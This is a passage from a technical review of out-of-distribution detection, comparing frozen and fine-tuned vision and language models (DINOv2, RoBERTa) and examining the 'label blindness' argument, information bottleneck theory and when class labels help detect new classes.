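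An AUROC of 28.55% is much worse than guessing. It means that the Mahalanobis score ranks a random withheld patch as more familiar than a random known patch about 71% of the time. The features of the two groups therefore do differ, but in a way that makes the withheld patches look more typical. The kNN result supports this reading, since kNN detected a useful difference in features from the same model. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to frozen features that identify the image as histopathology but contain no information about the tissue type. Taken literally, that explanation would give both groups the same distribution of scores, with an AUROC near 50% and an FPR@95 near 95%.

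The Mahalanobis and kNN scores can disagree. Suppose the known patches of one tissue type form two equal groups, perhaps because of lighter and darker staining, at −2 and 2 on some feature. Their average is 0 and their variance is 4. Now suppose all patches of a withheld type lie at 0. The Mahalanobis score is 4/4 = 1 for a known patch and 0 for a withheld one, so the detector ranks every withheld patch as more familiar than every known one. The kNN score reverses this ranking, because a known patch has many stored patches nearby and scores about 0, while a withheld patch is 2 away from the nearest stored patch.

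The example shows that an average can lie where there are no known images, though whether something like this happened with colon tissue is unknown. It also shows why a developer could not fix the problem just by reversing the score. Reversal would raise the AUROC on colon tissue to about 71% but worsen detection on the other seven datasets, and the developer would need examples of the unknown tissue to know that reversal would help there.

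Mahalanobis had the lower in-domain FPR@95 on six of the eight datasets, including garbage, where it had 78.0% and kNN had 87.2%. kNN did better only on colon tissue and on food, where it had 80.0% and Mahalanobis had 89.3%. Without colon tissue, the averages would be 78.9% for Mahalanobis and 81.0% for kNN. The choice of score can matter a great deal on a particular dataset, but neither score comes close to solving the in-domain problem.

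### Fine-tuned networks on withheld classes

Yang and colleagues tested whether training a network to tell the known classes apart helps it detect new ones. They fine-tuned two networks on the known classes of each dataset: a ResNet-50 initialized with ImageNet weights and the same small DINOv2. They then applied eight scores to each network. The average in-domain FPR@95 ranged from 64.1% to 76.5%, depending on the network and the score. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, where Yang and colleagues averaged over ten datasets, the corresponding range was 59.9% to 74.5%.

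These networks therefore do better than the frozen model but still raise at least 600 false alarms per 1,000 familiar images, and they miss many more images from other domains. Yang and colleagues describe in-domain detection on such datasets as largely unsolved.

The results for individual datasets show where fine-tuning helps. All figures are in-domain FPR@95 in percent:

| Dataset | Frozen DINOv2, Mahalanobis | Frozen DINOv2, kNN | Fine-tuned DINOv2, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned DINOv2, kNN | Fine-tuned ResNet-50, Mahalanobis |
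|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 100.0 | 67.4 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 40.6 |
| Tissue | 88.8 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 91.3 |
| EuroSAT | 65.1 | 69.1 | 36.9 | 31.7 | 51.4 |
| Fashion | 63.3 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Food | 89.3 | 80.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 | 76.8 |
| Rock | 87.1 | 91.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| Yoga | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 80.2 | 70.7 |
| Garbage | 78.0 | 87.2 | 73.1 | 79.3 | 57.5 |
| Average of rows | 81.5 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 68.4 |

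Most of the improvement from fine-tuning DINOv2 comes from colon tissue and satellite images. On the other six datasets, the average falls only from 81.1% to 79.2% with Mahalanobis, and from 83.0% to 78.8% with kNN. The overall averages therefore overstate the improvement on most of the datasets.

The classifier's accuracy may be part of the reason. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 classified 99.7% of known colon patches and 99.3% of known satellite images correctly, but only 79% of kidney tissues, 67% of rocks and 53% of foods. A network that often confuses the known classes with one another has probably not learned features that would set a new class apart. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good detection, though, since the same network was 98.4% accurate on clothes but had an FPR@95 of 75.5% with Mahalanobis.

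Clothes are also the clearest case of a frozen model doing better than a fine-tuned one. With the same Mahalanobis score, frozen DINOv2 had an FPR@95 of 63.3%, about 12 points lower than the ResNet-50, and an AUROC of 78.5% compared with 75.6%. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the results vary considerably between splits. Compared with the fine-tuned DINOv2, the frozen model had a slightly better FPR@95 and a slightly worse AUROC, so the two are best treated as equal. Fine-tuning on the known clothes evidently did little to separate them from the unknown ones.

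Detectors made specially for medical images also seem to have trouble with new classes that look similar to the training classes. *DIsoN* (2025) introduces a detector that compares each new image directly with the training data, and tests it on tissue patches. Its best version had an AUROC of 98.3% on patches with a different stain but only 69.0% on patches of a different type of cancer. The 69.0% was still the highest score among the methods compared, about 4.5 points above the next best.

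A hospital could also use a frozen model trained on pathology images instead of general photographs. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two models that had learned to match tissue images with medical text. They tested detectors on more than 14,700 slides, with OOD slides ranging from very different tissue to closely related diseases. A detector could compare a slide with the written names of the known diseases or with one example slide of each. Each method alone was a strong baseline but performed less well on some kinds of shift. Combining them outperformed both, as well as 40 existing detectors that used the same features. Specialised pretraining therefore helps, but detection also depends on what the features are compared with.

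### Broader image collections

Frozen models look better in tests on broader image collections. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used ImageNet-1K as the ID set and took OOD images from collections of plants and animals, scenes and textures. Frozen DINOv2 with kNN did much better than the other foundation models tested, including several versions of CLIP. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made it worse on three of the four OOD sets. Leaving the model frozen would still be a poor choice for detecting new tissue types in colon slides.

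Frozen models can also do well on tests labelled "near-OOD". In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. They paired a large version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with a detector that learns from unlabelled images what typical ID features look like. The AUROC was 94.3%, close to that of earlier models that needed fine-tuning with labels.

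Two differences between the tests may explain why this seems to contradict the average of 62.31% on specialised datasets. First, the CIFAR classes are as different as aeroplanes and apples, whereas the withheld colon tissues differ from the known ones only in finer details. Second, Barkley and colleagues found that detection improved from the small to the large version of DINOv3, while Yang and colleagues used the smallest version of the older DINOv2. A larger frozen model might therefore reduce the 81% in-domain FPR@95, but it is hard to predict by how much from CIFAR, because its classes are so easy to tell apart.

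### The same gap in text

Uppaal, Hu and Li had earlier found a similar gap in language models in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023). They extracted each text's features from RoBERTa, released in 2019, without training it further. They then applied the kNN and Mahalanobis scores to these features and compared the results with those of fine-tuned versions of the model.

Their first eight tests took the known texts and the OOD texts from different datasets. In seven, the known texts were posts from 20 online newsgroups, and the OOD texts included film reviews, image captions and requests to a digital assistant. In the eighth, the known texts were film reviews and the OOD texts were short sentences from another set of film reviews. These sentences belong to known classes and differ only in style, like the Yelp reviews in Arora and colleagues' tests.

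In another test within a single domain, the researchers split a collection of news articles by category and treated some categories as known and the rest as OOD.

This paper uses the other convention for FPR@95, so the figures below, in percent, show missed OOD texts and not false alarms:

| Known texts | OOD texts | Frozen, kNN | Frozen, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned, kNN | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
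| Newsgroup posts | News articles | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 23.4 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 28.5 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 1.9 | 1.2 | 29.2 | 20.6 |
| Film reviews | Short film-review sentences | 21.0 | 0.4 | 74.1 | 61.8 |
| News, known categories | News, withheld categories | 84.5 | 93.9 | 46.5 | 46.7 |

Frozen RoBERTa had an FPR@95 of 0% on six of the eight domain changes, whichever score it used. On withheld news categories, its AUROC was 81.6% with kNN and only 55.0% with Mahalanobis. Fine-tuning on the known categories raised these to 92.5% and 87.7%.

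News articles appear in two rows of the table. When the known texts were newsgroup posts, the frozen model's detector caught all or nearly all of the news articles. When the known texts were other news articles, kNN accepted 84.5% of the articles from withheld categories as known. The difficulty of detecting news articles therefore depends on which known texts the detector compares them with.

The two scores again gave different results within a domain. On the withheld categories, frozen RoBERTa's AUROC was about 27 points lower with Mahalanobis than with kNN, while both scores did almost perfectly on most domain changes. As with colon tissue, distances to class averages were less informative than distances to individual examples.

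Uppaal and colleagues tested three ways of fine-tuning, and the table shows results for the most common one, ordinary training to predict the category. For withheld news, they report the same figures in every column for one of the other methods. This may be a copying error, since two different training methods are unlikely to give identical results. The third method gave slightly different figures but led to the same conclusion, with an AUROC of 91.8% for kNN.

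### From domain clusters to class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues explain these results by how RoBERTa arranges texts in its feature space. Before fine-tuning, texts from one domain form a single tight cluster, whatever their class. Texts from another domain form a separate cluster, so even a simple distance score can tell the two domains apart. A withheld news category, however, lies inside the same cluster as the known categories.

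In the frozen model, the average feature vectors of two news categories were only 3.1 degrees apart on average, while a typical article's vector was 9.2 degrees from the average of its own category. The categories overlap almost completely, which may be why distance to the closest average detected out-of-distribution articles so poorly.

Fine-tuning splits this single cluster into one cluster per class. After one pass through the training data, the category averages were 88.7 degrees apart, and a typical article was 33.9 degrees from its own category's average. Articles had spread out within each category, but much less than the categories had moved apart. Uppaal and colleagues also compared how far withheld and known articles were from the closest known category. Withheld articles were about 0.1 degrees further away before fine-tuning and 12.2 degrees further away afterward, which made them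 easier to detect with distance scores.

The same change makes other domains harder to detect. The fine-tuned model pushes every text toward one of the known classes. Texts from another domain fit none of them well and end up between the class clusters, often near the classes they most resemble. The known texts have also spread out, so distance separates the two domains less clearly.

The effect grows as training continues. For newsgroup posts against the sentence pairs, the AUROC of one version of fine-tuning fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore suggest stopping early, which loses some classification accuracy but keeps more of the model's ability to detect new domains. Training only a linear classifier on the frozen model's features was a poor alternative, with 61% accuracy after 100 passes, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning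 after ten.

The cluster account fits the measurements well, but it doesn't explain why pretraining places the texts where it does. It also suggests that the embeddings reflect either domain or class, but the kNN result on withheld news was well above chance even before fine-tuning. The single cluster evidently has some internal structure that corresponds to the categories.

### Tests with newer language models

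*Trust The Typical* (2026) points out that the features of earlier language models lie in a narrow cone, as RoBERTa's small angles illustrate, while those of large language models are spread more evenly. A wider spread leaves more room for differences between classes, but those differences may still not determine which texts are close together.

*Trust The Typical* also repeats the account of Uppaal and colleagues and calls it a "paradox" that fine-tuning a model for a task makes it a worse detector. That description fits texts from new domains, but fine-tuning made the detector much better at catching withheld news categories. That result matters more to a developer who wants to catch new kinds of request within one domain.

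Liu et al. (a different group from the one behind the energy score) found that large language models detect OOD text well without fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning on ID data can improve them further. Yang and colleagues summarise these experiments in their survey of foundation models.

The most direct evidence on model size comes from Barkley and colleagues, who tested frozen 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, a family of open language models. One test used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some of which match none of its functions. The other treated sentences from film reviews as known texts and various other collections as OOD. Without using class labels, they compared a Mahalanobis score based on a single overall average with their own detector, which examines the features more locally.

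Both detectors improved as the models grew, and the gap between them nearly closed. With frozen BERT, an older model similar to RoBERTa, the local detector was better on the assistant requests and the Mahalanobis score was better on the film reviews. The shrinking gap suggests that large differences between scores, such as those on withheld news and colon tissue, may be partly a weakness of older or smaller models. If so, a developer using a larger model could worry less about which score to use.

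The requests in CLINC150 are all short messages to an assistant, but they cover many subjects. An out-of-scope request may concern something quite unlike the assistant's functions, which makes it easier to detect than a news category that closely resembles the known ones. Good results on CLINC150 therefore do not show that larger language models can detect every new class.

Requests to a bank are a stricter test, because every message concerns the same business. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) tests a detector on Banking77, a collection of such requests, as well as on CLINC150 and a set of programming questions. The detector uses features from MiniLM, a small language model trained to give similar features to sentences with similar meanings. It groups the known requests into several clusters, learns a boundary around them, and rejects any request outside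 it. It did better than the other methods in the comparison. This suggests that even a small model can be useful for requests within a narrow domain if its features reflect meaning and the detector allows for several clusters.

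## Why training without labels can leave a model blind to new classes

DINOv2 and RoBERTa learned their features without class labels. A network trained this way keeps information that is useful for its training task, which may not include the differences between tissue types or news categories. Yang and colleagues prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that under certain conditions the features contain no information about the classes, so no detector that relies on them can recognise a new class. They call this label blindness. How much label blindness explains in practice depends on how closely real networks meet those conditions.

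### The argument

Suppose a network learns from photographs of faces by predicting their rotation, which may be 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A developer trains it on some facial expressions and hopes to use its features to detect others. The argument that this must fail has four steps:

1. Training compresses the image. The network keeps what it needs to predict the rotation and discards the rest.
2. The class depends on something else. A smile is a smile at any angle, so the expression and the rotation are independent.
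3. The features therefore contain no information about the expression.
4. Choosing which expressions count as known cannot restore that information. Happy and sad faces come in the same mix of rotations as all faces do, so training on them alone gives the network no new reason to learn expressions.

If every step holds, known and withheld expressions produce the same distribution of features, and any score computed from those features has an AUROC of 50%.

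Yang and colleagues state this in general terms by treating an image x as two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The answer to the training task depends only on x₁, and the class depends only on x₂. They conclude that the learned features z contain no information about x₂, or I(x₂; z) = 0.

### The loss function

The compression step comes from information bottleneck theory, which describes training as the search for features that minimise this loss:

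L = I(x; z) − βI(z; y)

Here y is the correct answer to the training task, which in the example is the rotation, not the expression. The objective penalizes the first term, I(x; z), which is the information the features hold about the image. It rewards the second, I(z; y), which is the information they hold about the correct answer. The constant β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

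Four equally likely rotations amount to two bits of information, and two equally likely expressions amount to one. With β = 2, the possible losses are:

| What the features record | I(x; z) | I(z; y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expression | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotation | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Rotation and expression | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Recording the rotation alone gives the lowest loss. Adding the expression costs one bit and does nothing for the task.

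The general proof follows the same reasoning. It considers only features that are sufficient, meaning that they keep everything in the image that helps to answer the training task. All sufficient features have the same I(z; y), so only the cost can differ between them. That cost has two parts:

I(x; z) = I(x; z | y) + I(z; y)

Yang and colleagues call the first part superfluous information because it concerns the image but not the answer. The loss is lowest when this part is zero. Any information about x₂ would increase this part, so the features that minimize the loss contain none.

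This notion of compression is very strict. If ResNet-50 compressed fully while learning to predict rotation, its 2,048 features would together hold two bits. The network would have discarded the expression, along with the person's identity, the lighting and the background.

### From known classes to unknown ones

The last step of the argument relies on the lemma that if x₁ and x₂ are independent, selecting images by x₂ does not change the distribution of x₁. The lemma is correct, but a real dataset can violate the independence assumption. For example, if people tended to tilt their heads when they laughed, expression and rotation would not be independent.

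Yang and colleagues conclude more from the lemma than their loss function supports. They train the network on images of known classes but conclude that its features hold no information about any class, known or unknown. The loss can push the network to give happy and sad faces the same features, but it does not determine the features of an angry face, because no angry face occurs in training. In principle, the network could ignore every difference between the known expressions and still respond to a new one. A network that ignores the difference between happy and sad faces will probably ignore anger too, because networks usually treat similar inputs in similar ways, but this is an assumption that the theorem does not prove.

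Yang and colleagues also conclude that no label-free detector can work for every possible set of classes. Any compression discards some information, and someone could always define classes by that information. They cite an earlier theorem by Federici and colleagues, which is a similar result about prediction. The conclusion is true, but it is little help in judging a detector for a particular application. The discarded information might be the exact noise in each pixel, which no hospital uses to classify its slides.

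### How much information a detector needs

Exact independence is rare, so Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover cases where the features hold a little information about the class. The inequality gives a minimum for the probability of error, e, of anyone who tries to guess y from the features:

H_b(e) + e log₂(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

|Y| is the number of possible answers, and H_b(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For OOD detection, let y be whether an image belongs to a known or an unknown class. If the two are equally likely, H(y) is one bit and the second term disappears, because log₂(1) = 0. This leaves:

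H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(z; y)

With 0.1 bits of information, for instance, H_b(e) must be at least 0.9, which requires an error rate of at least 31.6%.

| Information in the features (bits) | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | about 44% |
| 0.1 | about 32% |
| 0.5 | about 11% |

Yang and colleagues use the term "approximate label blindness" for cases where the information is so close to zero that the minimum error is too high for a reliable detector. In the table, a tenth of a bit already allows a detector that is much better than guessing, though not one that a hospital would want to rely on.

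These figures assume equal numbers of known and unknown images. If one image in a hundred were unknown, a detector that labeled every image as known would be wrong only 1% of the time but would miss every unknown image.

The inequality also implies that a low error rate proves the features hold a lot of information, but a high error rate does not prove that they hold little. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues make both inferences about domain information, but the second is invalid.

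### Tests on faces, cars and food

Yang and colleagues tested their prediction with the adjacent benchmark, which withholds a quarter of a dataset's classes. They compared five kinds of method on datasets of facial expressions, car models and dishes.

The supervised baseline was a ResNet-50 trained to classify the known classes, with MSP as its OOD score. The researchers trained two more ResNet-50s without labels on the same kind of images, one with SimCLR and one to predict rotation. For these two, they used the kNN score and SSD, which is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of all the ID images.

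The fourth method used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on the known images. It covered parts of a test image with a checkerboard pattern, filled in the gaps, and compared the result with the original by either pixel values (MSE) or how similar the two images look (LPIPS). The model should reconstruct unfamiliar images less accurately.

The last method was CLIPN, an extension of CLIP that is also trained to judge when a description does not fit an image. It needs the names of the known classes but no training on the dataset. Yang and colleagues turned its outputs into a score in three ways, using MSP and two rules called "competing to win" and "agreeing to differ".

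The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three splits:

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, MSP | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, kNN | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR, SSD | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation, kNN | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Rotation, SSD | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion, LPIPS | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Diffusion, MSE | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| CLIPN, competing to win | 47.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
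| CLIPN, agreeing to differ | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |
| CLIPN, MSP | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 |

On faces and cars, every method trained without labels performed close to chance. Some of the face results varied by more than four points between splits, so an AUROC of 55% there is weak evidence of doing better than chance. SimCLR did somewhat better on food, which suggests that its features held some information about dishes.

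The supervised baseline did much better but was still poor, with an FPR@95 of 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food. The supervised network used MSP while the label-free networks used distance scores, so part of the difference could come from the scores rather than the training labels.

Yang and colleagues also looked at which parts of a face affected the SimCLR features. In their example, the features did not depend strongly on the regions that show expression, such as the mouth and eyebrows. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one image.

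The same kind of network easily detected images from other domains. With kNN, SimCLR separated faces, cars and food from CIFAR-10 photographs with AUROCs of 99.7%, 98.1% and 99.8%. The gap between detecting new domains and detecting new classes therefore appears even in a ResNet-50 trained without labels on a single small dataset, not only in foundation models.

### When the training task happens to fit the classes

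Results on the same benchmark were better for the CIFAR datasets, whose classes are more varied:

| Method | AUROC on CIFAR-10 (%) | AUROC on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, MSP | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| SimCLR, kNN | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| SimCLR, SSD | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Rotation, kNN | 71.4 | 48.1 |
| Rotation, SSD | 71.1 | 47.9 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that SimCLR also learns relevant features more easily on these datasets. Rotation prediction was useful on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, so independence depends on both the task and the classes. To tell whether a photograph is upright, a network may have to recognise legs or wheels, which also help to separate animals from vehicles but help much less to separate one car model from another.

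SimCLR fits the independence assumption less well than rotation does, because the model of a car can help the network match two altered versions of a photograph. The network may not need that clue if the background or the camera angle is enough. Yang and colleagues summarise their theorem by saying that a network won't learn class features if it can do its task without them, but the theorem covers only class features that are independent of the task. A real network might or might not learn class features that are useful but unnecessary.

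### Why CLIPN fails on faces

CLIPN had the best results in the experiment on cars and food, but was close to guessing or worse on faces. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its training captions. They searched CC3M, a collection of captioned images used to train CLIPN, for the names of the classes. Captions that mention a BMW 3 Series, a Honda Odyssey, pizza or a donut tend to accompany pictures of those things. Images captioned "angry" often contain no human face, and one shows an angry fist. CLIPN could therefore learn what a Honda Odyssey looks like but had less opportunity to learn what distinguishes an angry face from a frightened one.

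The supervised network's results support this explanation. Its AUROC was about the same on faces as on cars, so the expressions do not seem much harder to tell apart in the images themselves. But the evidence is informal. Yang and colleagues show a few examples from CC3M but did not change the captions and retrain the model. They also did not examine the far larger collection of captioned images used to train CLIP, which CLIPN builds on.

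CLIPN's success on cars and food is consistent with the theorem because captions often name the class, which provides much of the information that labels would. Yang and colleagues accept that their theory does not extend to pretraining that uses labels in this way.

### Do real networks compress this much?

Yang and colleagues treat compression as generally applicable to deep networks, but researchers have disagreed about it for years. The original hypothesis was that a network trains in two phases, first taking in information about its inputs and then, over a longer period, discarding what it does not need. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) reviews the evidence and describes the results for supervised networks as inconsistent. Yang and colleagues cite the same review for the claim that self-supervised learning seeks the most compressed features.

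The first experiments used small networks of up to seven layers on a simple two-class task. Saxe and colleagues later found no compression in networks with ReLU, a very common activation function. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reports that others did find compression with ReLU when the inputs contained information irrelevant to the task.

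Part of the disagreement is about measurement. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) argues that I(x; z) cannot accurately measure compression in most networks that have no randomness. Such a network turns each image into one exact vector, and two different images rarely get the same vector. In theory, the vector therefore still identifies the image, even if the differences between vectors are too small to be useful. Researchers who round the values will find some information loss, but the amount depends on how coarsely they round.

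*Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids this problem by studying networks whose values are already rounded, so the calculation can be exact. Larger networks showed no compression because they lost no information, even at low precision. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) concludes instead that modern convolutional networks do compress information during training.

Spiridonov and colleagues tested how well a simple decoder can reconstruct each layer's input from its output, which avoids estimating mutual information. They used nine networks trained on ImageNet and excluded layers that process single pixels. The decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer. At the last layer it recovered between 10% and 40% in seven of the networks, but 66% in MobileNetV2 and 79% in EfficientNet-B0. A stronger decoder might recover more. Some of the loss also comes from a network's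 design rather than its training, since a layer with few outputs cannot preserve everything. The networks discard a lot of information, but they still keep far more than the answer to their task.

The evidence against full compression is more direct for DINOv2. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) describes a decoder that reconstructs images from the features of a frozen DINOv2. The reconstructions were as good as or better than those of SD-VAE, a network built to compress and reconstruct images. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) finds that frozen image models retain the fine detail needed for reconstruction, and combines several of their last layers to use that detail.

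These decoders receive a separate feature vector for every small patch of the image, whereas an OOD detector usually uses one vector for the whole image. That single vector could lack details that the patch vectors preserve. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) comes closer to the detector's situation by reconstructing images from only four of DINOv2's vectors, called registers, which are not tied to any particular patch. The published examples include a heron among foliage and an obelisk against a blue sky. The researchers chose some examples after seeing the results, and a decoder can fill in plausible details from its own training. Even so, a few vectors seem to hold much more than full compression would allow.

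In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues concede that full compression may not occur in practice, but maintain that every network compresses to some degree. That is probably right, but it leaves open which information a network loses, and whether that includes the difference between two tissue types.

### How far the theorem applies to DINOv2

Each network in the faces, cars and food experiments trained on only the known classes of one dataset, at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, whereas DINOv2 trained on 142 million varied images. Features that don't help distinguish one car photograph from another may help distinguish images in such a large collection, so DINOv2's training task is less likely to be independent of any particular set of classes.

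According to *DINOv2*, Meta also chose training images by retrieving web images that resembled those in a list of existing datasets, including Food-101 and Stanford Cars. The model was trained without class labels, but its training data contained many pictures like the ones in these tests.

The frozen features contain class information in such cases. With a linear probe, the second-smallest version of DINOv2 correctly identified 92.8% of dishes among 101 classes and 88.2% of cars among 196. By Fano's inequality, if the 101 dishes are equally likely, an error rate of 7.2% requires the features to hold at least 5.8 of the 6.66 bits needed to identify a dish. Yet the smallest DINOv2, with the Mahalanobis score, had an AUROC of only 58.9% for withheld dishes. Although this version is smaller, it seems very unlikely to have lost nearly all of that information.

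In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite the label-blindness paper to explain why frozen DINOv2 misses new classes, and write that self-supervised features have no structure that separates classes. That is clearly wrong for food. *Domain Feature Collapse* makes the weaker claim that pretrained models lack the features for a narrow domain very different from their training data. This is more plausible for kidney tissue than for food, but it would need to be tested separately.

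### Connections between known and unknown classes

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, look for the conditions under which labels help most, rather than those under which detection must fail.

In one example, the known classes are two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx. A third breed, the Scottish Fold, is near-OOD, and dogs are far-OOD. A network trained without labels may place all three breeds together, because its training data doesn't identify the breeds. Training with labels pushes the two known breeds apart, which can also separate the third breed from them. Dogs are already some distance from the cats without labels, so labels make less difference to detecting them.

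To make this precise, Du and colleagues treat the images as points in a graph. They take each original image and imagine all the altered versions of it, for example cropped or blurred ones. Two altered images have a strong connection if they are likely to come from the same original:

w(x, x′) = E[T(x | x̄) T(x′ | x̄)]

T(x | x̄) is the probability that altering the original x̄ produces x, and E is the average over all originals. Two different photographs of Ragdolls can be connected if cropping and blurring could make them look the same. Labels add connections between images of the same class. The features come from the main patterns of connection in the graph, and the paper shows that a form of contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes SimCLR, finds the same features.

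An OOD image gets its place through its connections to the ID images. If a Scottish Fold has strong connections to both known breeds, it ends up among them. Du and colleagues then consider the best linear classifier for separating ID from OOD features, and compare its error with and without labels. In simplified form, the guaranteed benefit of labels is proportional to at least:

[1 + ‖A_OI‖² (2N² − ‖A‖²)] ‖q‖²

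Here N is the number of ID images, A_OI holds the connections between OOD and ID images, A holds those among ID images, and q measures how strongly the ID images are connected to the labelled classes. The inner bracket is always positive, so the guarantee grows as the OOD images become more closely connected to the ID images. It also grows when the ID images have few connections among themselves without labels.

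The guarantee covers only an upper limit on the classifier's error, so it does not prove that the real benefit grows in the same way. In a small simulation with three known classes, labels reduced the error from 0.09 to 0 for near-OOD data. For far-OOD data, the error was 0 with or without labels.

### How much labels helped on CIFAR

Du and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without labels. They used CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data and images of street numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD data. They scored the images with a linear classifier trained to separate the features of ID images from those of 300,000 other random images. Training with labels raised AUROC by 12.3 points for near-OOD and 6.06 points for far-OOD, as the theory predicts.

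The difference is less clear with the kNN score, which needs no OOD examples and is closer to what a deployed detector would use. The table shows the AUROC gain from labels, in points. Apart from the published 6.06, the far-OOD figures are averages over the paper's five far sets.

| ID set and score | Near-OOD gain | Far-OOD gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, linear classifier | 12.3 | 6.06 |
| CIFAR-10, linear classifier | 5.8 | 1.7 |
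| CIFAR-100, kNN | 15.7 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, kNN | 9.0 | 7.8 |

The kNN averages also combine very different results across OOD sets. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, training with labels raised AUROC by 28.0 points on one set of resized scenes, far more than on the near-OOD set, but lowered it by 7.5 points on street numbers. Labels usually help, but the nearness of the OOD data only roughly predicts how much.

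Later results on specialised datasets are also mixed. Yang and colleagues had recommended combining labels with contrastive learning, as Du and colleagues do. When Yang and colleagues tried such a method on the eight datasets in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, it lowered the in-domain FPR@95 of a ResNet-50 from 70.3% to 64.7% with kNN but raised it from 70.1% to 80.8% with Mahalanobis.

Even with labels, a network learns only what separates the known classes. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently misclassifies an aeroplane because the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

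Du and colleagues also trained the linear classifier on part of the same OOD set that they used for testing. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the classifier then reached an AUROC of 85.9% using features learned without labels, compared with about 55% when it had learned from random other images. Features learned with labels did only 3.08 points better in this easier test. The label-free features therefore contained much of the information needed to recognise the new classes, but the detector could use it only after seeing examples of them.

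## Whether class information is missing or outweighed

Du and colleagues could detect new classes from label-free features once their classifier had seen examples of those classes. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that self-supervised features have no structure that separates classes. Yang and colleagues base the claim on how poorly frozen DINOv2 detects withheld classes, but the cause may be the score used for detection rather than the features. A hospital would need another network if its features lack class information, but could keep its network and change the score if the score gives that information too little weight.

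### One informative direction among 101

Suppose a network gives every image 101 features that vary independently, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one over the ID images. The score is the squared distance from the ID mean, which is the sum of the 101 squared features. Because every variance is one, this is also the Mahalanobis score with one overall mean.

Images of a new class differ from ID images in one direction only, where they lie 3 units away on average. Images from a new domain lie 3 units away in 20 directions. An ordinary direction adds 1 to the score on average, with a variance of 2. A displaced direction adds 3² + 1 = 10, with a variance of 2 + 4 × 3² = 38. The totals are:

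| Images | Average score | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 101 × 1 = 101 | 101 × 2 = 202 |
| New class | 100 × 1 + 10 = 110 | 100 × 2 + 38 = 238 |
| New domain | 81 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 281 | 81 × 2 + 20 × 38 = 922 |

For the new class, the difference between an OOD score and an ID score averages 9 and has a variance of 202 + 238 = 440, so its standard deviation is about 21. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive. A sum of this many terms is close to a normal distribution, which gives

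AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / 21.0) = Φ(0.43) ≈ 67%

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For the new domain, the difference averages 180 with a standard deviation of 33.5. AUROC is then Φ(5.4), or practically 100%.

Now suppose someone tells the detector which direction matters, and it uses that one feature as its score. The difference between a new-class image and an ID image averages 3 and has a variance of 2:

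AUROC = Φ(3 / 1.41) = Φ(2.12) ≈ 98%

A detector given the direction but not the sign of the new class's shift along it would have to square the feature, but its AUROC would still be about 97%.

The features are the same in all these calculations. If half the images were new, a threshold of 1.5 on the informative feature would misclassify only 6.7% of all images, so by Fano's inequality the features contain at least 0.65 of the one bit needed to tell new images from known ones. Yet a squared-distance threshold that catches 95% of the new class would also flag about 86% of the known images (its FPR@95), which is not much better than the 95% for a useless score.

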